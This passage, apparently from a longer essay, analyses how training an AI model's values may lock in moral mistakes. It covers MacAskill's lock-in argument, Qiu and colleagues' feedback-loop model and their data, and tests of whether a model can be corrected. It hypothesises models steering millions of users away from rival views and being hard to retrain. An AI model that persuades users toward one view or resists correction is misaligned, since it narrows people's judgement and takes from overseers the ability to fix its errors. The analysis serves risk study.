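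Young has not tested the proposal and acknowledges that it guarantees "self-consistency, not alignment with human values". The discarded documents do leave a useful record of what each model rejected, and changes between rounds show how the models' interpretation of the constitution shifted. Young also suggests making disfavoured documents less frequent rather than deleting them. That would keep more of the rival view, but not indefinitely. If an essay's weight halved every round, about 3% of it would remain after five rounds. A safer version would return to the full archive before each round and have people review documents that successive models judged differently.

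### The lock-in argument

A mistake that one developer can't correct is serious, but other developers may avoid it. The philosopher William MacAskill is concerned with mistakes that a whole society might become unable to correct. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Applied to AI models, the argument runs roughly as follows:

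1. Society's values are still open to change, and choices made now can influence them.
2. Models learn values from people and pass them back, so an opinion can gain confidence without gaining evidence.
3. If people and models trust one another enough, most people may settle on the same values, right or wrong.
4. Once they have, those values become very hard to change.
5. A developer who makes models one-sided now may therefore help to make a moral mistake last.

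Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls MacAskill's starting claims contentious, including the claim that societies are flexible early and rigid later. The revival of retributivism shows that opinion can change after a long period of apparent agreement, but this may not always be possible, since no earlier society got its information from AI models.

For the feedback between models and people, the main source is Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They imagine N − 1 users and one model trying to estimate a quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements and tells the model what they believe. The model combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. If the model gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁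 and each user gives the model's a weight of λ₂, the group fails to reach the truth when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the left side is exactly 1 and the group still finds the right answer. At 0.11, it is 1.21 and the group becomes confident in a wrong answer. A little trust is therefore enough for such a loop to mislead the group, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to any one opinion as a group grows. The mathematical model also fits moral questions only loosely, because nobody can measure the answer to a question such as what punishment a burglar deserves.

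In a simulation, Qiu and colleagues gave 100 AI agents opinions from a Reddit debating forum. The agents repeatedly consulted an AI authority that drew its opinions from theirs. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the range. However, the same small OpenAI model simulated both the agents and the authority, so its tendencies may have contributed.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations and found that the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. Variety also tended to fall after a new version of a model came out. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

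The claim that such values would be hard to change has the least support. Forethought's version of the argument requires effects about as persistent as extinction, and a year of chat records can't show that effects would last that long. People can also check facts, read old books and argue with one another, whereas the users in Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model never talk to each other.

If the argument succeeds, it can count against shaping as well as removal, because the loop depends on what the model tells people, not on what it represents internally. If the filtered and shaped models both recommend rehabilitation every time and never mention an objection, they have the same effect on their users. Shaping helps only if the model explains rival views, or if the developer later uses the model's knowledge of those views to revise it.

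### How shaping can entrench a value

A shaped model might entrench its values more effectively than a filtered one because it represents the opposing arguments. Suppose a law student thinks that the embezzler deserves twenty-five years. The filtered model, which has no concept of deserved punishment, would probably discuss deterrence and fail to persuade the student. The shaped model could state the student's position well and then give the best reply to it. Over millions of conversations, such replies could leave few people who would want the model revised. Qiu and colleagues cite studies in which language models influenced people's opinions through conversation, search and help with writing, though they add that influence need not be harmful or irreversible.

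A developer could reduce this risk by separating explanation from persuasion. When a user asks about the embezzler, the model could give its recommendation and the strongest objection to it without trying to persuade the user. Researchers could then check whether users were better able to explain the view they rejected, and how many changed their minds.

Shaping can also make the model itself harder to change. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI found that broad training in beneficial traits made good behaviour more persistent, and Huang and colleagues' results suggest that varied examples do the same. If the trained preference is wrong, that persistence makes the mistake harder to correct. Training the model to be open to correction, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did, might help, but a model that accepts correction politely in conversation can still be difficult to retrain.

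The developer could test this before releasing either kind of model. A separate team would receive a copy of the model, the archived text and instructions to make desert an upper limit on punishment. The team would record how much training the change took, whether it survived later training on tax law, and what else it damaged. A second team would attempt the same change without the archive or the earlier checkpoints. If both teams succeeded easily, the model would be open to tampering. If both failed, the developer would know before release that it could not correct its mistake.
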